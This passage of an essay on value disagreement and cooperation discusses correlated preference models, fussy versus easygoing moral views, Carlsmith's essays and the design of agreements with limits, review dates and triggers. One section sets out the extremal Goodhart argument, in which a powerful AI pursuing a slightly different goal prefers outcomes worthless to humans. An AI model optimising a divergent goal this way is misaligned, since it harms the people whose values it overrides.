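But however many options there are, Dev expects Ana's favourite to give him 80% of what his own would. With a million options, her favourite beats all but about 50 of the others by his scores. The chance that he would score her favourite below average is roughly 5% with ten options and practically zero with 1,000. So as the number of options grows in this model, they become less likely to share a favourite but more likely to consider each other's favourite good.

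The correlation between Ana's and Dev's scores may hold only for familiar options, in which case Dev can do much worse. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 across 1,000 familiar options, and technology then adds a million new ones on which their scores are unrelated. Ana's favourite is now almost certainly one of the new options, so Dev's expected score for it drops from 2.59 to 0, the average for an option picked at random. If the correlation among the new options is −0.5, his expected score is about −2.4.

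Even then, they may have an overlap. Suppose their scores are unrelated and they will toss a coin for who gets to choose if they can't agree. The coin toss gives each an expected score of 2.43, half of 4.86. About 57 of the million options score at least 2.43 for both of them, so they can do better by agreeing on one of those.

The overlap disappears if they also think that nearly all the value lies in a few options. Suppose each extra point makes an option about 2.7 times as good. The coin toss is still worth about half as much as winning it, but an option half as good as Ana's favourite scores only 0.69 points lower. Among the million options, Ana and Dev will typically each find a few dozen that are at least half as good as their own favourite. The chance that their lists share an option is less than one in a thousand, so they would both rather toss the coin.

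New options make an old one unacceptable only by improving what people expect to get without an agreement. People who might get exactly what they want have less reason to settle for something decent.

### Views on which few futures are nearly best

In one essay of *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view *fussy* if only a narrow range of futures achieves most of what is possible, and *easygoing* if many do. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

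One reason is that several things may all have to go right. In a simple version, the value of the future is the product of five factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03.

One future in a thousand scores above 0.48, and only about 1.5% of futures reach half that score. A civilisation of happy, free clones could lose nearly all its value because it lacks diversity.

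An overlap can also disappear because of scale. Some 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use, a perfect civilisation that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what is possible. The best uses of those resources are probably also far better than ordinary good ones, so achieving most of the possible value would require devoting nearly all the resources to one very specific purpose.

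The future that MacAskill and Moorhouse call "common-sense utopia" illustrates what this means for an agreement. In it, a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace at any time, and Earth is a natural paradise. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, their illustrative figures for this utopia are 0.8 on a view that puts a ceiling on value and 0.0001 on a view that doesn't. Somebody with the first view would give up this utopia for a gamble between the best future and extinction only if the best future had more than an 80% chance, while somebody with the second would do so at any chance above 1 in 10,000.

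A person who ranks outcomes this way could reject almost any moderate agreement for a slim chance of controlling everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that someone can consider a gamble more valuable and still think it wrong to take, for instance because it risks other people's lives. An agreement with such a person depends heavily on whether they have this kind of moral objection.

A ceiling on value doesn't always make a view easygoing. Some people might put a ceiling on how much good things can add and count bad things separately. Suppose they think a common-sense utopia in one solar system gets at least halfway to the ceiling, and that bad things count as much as good ones. If a civilisation spreads to 10²² stars, one star system's worth of bad things is enough to lose half the possible value. Ben's view is similar, except that he gives suffering even more weight.

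People can avoid this by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. That view is easygoing, but it has an odd consequence. If good and bad exactly cancelled out across millions of galaxies, the whole would be worth no more than extinction, yet adding one happy solar system would turn it into a mostly great future.

Being unsure which view is right may not help either. Someone who gives equal weight to two views with a ceiling and one without could average the ratings of common-sense utopia:

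(0.8 + 0.8 + 0.0001) / 3 ≈ 0.53.

This average looks fairly easygoing, but it assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three views. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the more plausible ways of comparing the views give more influence to the one without a ceiling, which makes the doubtful person fussy again.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is about which views survive philosophical scrutiny, but an overlap depends on the views people actually hold. They admit that fussiness isn't intuitively obvious, and most people would probably be delighted with common-sense utopia. The danger to an agreement comes more from a small number of powerful people with fussy views, or from people who become fussier as they reflect.

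Some choices are hard even for moderate people. Some environmentalists would agree with Ben that nobody should settle other stars, but other people would think that keeping a galaxy as a nature reserve wastes nearly all of it. Digital minds pose a similar problem, because giving them too few rights could wrong vast numbers of them, while giving them votes could let them outvote humanity permanently.

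### How different are people at the extreme?

In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses an argument that Yudkowsky's warnings about AI seem to rely on. The argument supposes that an AI has a goal slightly different from ours. The two goals are correlated among the options people normally consider, but a powerful AI searches a far larger space of options, where the correlation breaks down. The option it prefers most is therefore no better for us than a random arrangement of matter. Researchers call this "extremal Goodhart", and it is the case in which Dev's expected score fell to 0.

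Carlsmith observes that the argument isn't limited to AI. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, think in similar ways and read the same blogs. But taken to the extreme, classical utilitarians want a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarians want nothingness. If small differences in values really do ruin everything, people can't trust anyone else with the future, or even themselves tomorrow, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values a little.

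He presents this as somewhere the argument could lead, but he doesn't accept it. Nobody has worked out when and why the correlation breaks down, and he thinks a great many people would create futures far better than a universe of paperclips. One reader added the good objection that if more powerful beings with different values always made things worse for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, and it doesn't seem to be.

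Whether human values would diverge slightly or drastically in extreme futures remains an open question. Carlsmith suggests that people avoid having to answer it because societies rely partly on checks and balances, so people don't have to find out what their neighbours would do with total power.

In a later essay of the same series, *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines people who mainly want to own paperclips. They are kind, obey the law and fill their garages with paperclips. Their neighbours find this pointless but have no reason to stop them. Like Leibo and colleagues, Carlsmith thinks people can live together without sharing a goal, as long as they respect certain boundaries, deal with each other fairly and leave each other some freedom. An overlap in rules like these could survive even if people's ideal futures had nothing in common.

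Carlsmith then supposes that the paperclip lovers prosper and, without breaking any rule, come to own most of the resources of the future, while everyone else keeps a large and secure home. He would still consider it a catastrophic waste to turn nearly all the galaxies into paperclips, though a very different kind of wrong from killing people and taking what they own. Most people can therefore be badly disappointed with the result even when everyone follows the rules and lives in peace.

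Carlsmith also does not think that boundaries should protect everything inside them. Parents are not allowed to abuse a child in their own living room, and he would apply the same limit to digital minds that suffer on someone's home computer. People would still have to agree on which minds can suffer.

### Limits, review dates and triggers

A reader of Slate Star Codex concluded from Alexander's essay that people whose morality tells them to destroy the universe or drug everyone in it shouldn't do so, and should stick to things that several moral systems consider good. Another reader replied that this is excellent advice for practically everyone now alive, because they lack the power to do anything else. The advice becomes a problem in scenarios where somebody has that power.

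The advice is still useful to a group that has to act in the next few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people with different ends whose lists of priorities match near the top. Eventually they reach a point where pursuing a nearly best future for one of them rules out such a future for the other. But that point may be very far from today's world, and until then they can work through their lists together.

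People who cooperate on the basis of an overlap should say in advance where their agreement stops. Stix and Maas warned that agreements can collapse when nobody has stated their limits. The four people in the earlier example could require incident reports only for AI systems that humans can still switch off, and say that they have agreed on nothing beyond that. They would give up very little now, because every present case falls inside the limit.

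They could also set a review date. Members who worry about being stuck with a bad rule can accept it more easily for three years than permanently, and MacAskill lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep humanity's options open. But the world may change between reviews. If the change is equally likely to come at any time, a group that meets every two years will keep an outdated rule for a year on average. That delay is tolerable for a reporting form but could be disastrous if AI systems start improving themselves in the meantime.

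A trigger can prompt a review sooner than a fixed date. The group could agree to reopen the rule when AI systems do most AI research without human help, or when someone announces plans for a spacecraft that can copy itself. Outsiders must be able to check whether the trigger has occurred, since "when AI becomes dangerous" would restart the old argument. The trigger also has to come before any irreversible step, such as launching the spacecraft, because after that the group has nothing left to decide. It is probably safest to meet on the date or at the trigger, whichever comes first, and to ban irreversible steps until the meeting is over.

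Someone also has to decide what happens if the review meeting ends without agreement. Take MacAskill's proposed ban on settling other stars before 2100. If the ban lapses unless everyone renews it, Ana can end it by refusing, so Ben will have to offer her something to keep it. If it continues until everyone agrees to lift it, Ben has that advantage. Since each default favors one side, people should choose one early, while they don't know who will be stronger at the review. By then, one side may be far stronger and have much better options without an agreement. A review date gives the members a chance to make a new agreement, but it can't ensure that an overlap still exists.

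The prospects are best among people whose views have diminishing returns, meaning that each extra galaxy matters less to them than the one before. Suppose ten people divide everything equally. If value grows in proportion to resources, each gets 10% of what they would get from owning it all. If it grows with the square root, each gets about 32%. Now suppose someone is easily satisfied, so that a share s is worth

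s / (s + 0.01).

This person values a tenth of everything about 92% as much as all of it. Ten such people have little reason to fight and could trade to improve on an equal division.

Dividing things up helps Ben much less, because he cares about suffering in the other nine shares as well as his own. He needs a rule against cruelty that applies everywhere. Ana could probably accept that rule even in an extreme future, because hardly anything she wants to do with a galaxy requires cruelty.
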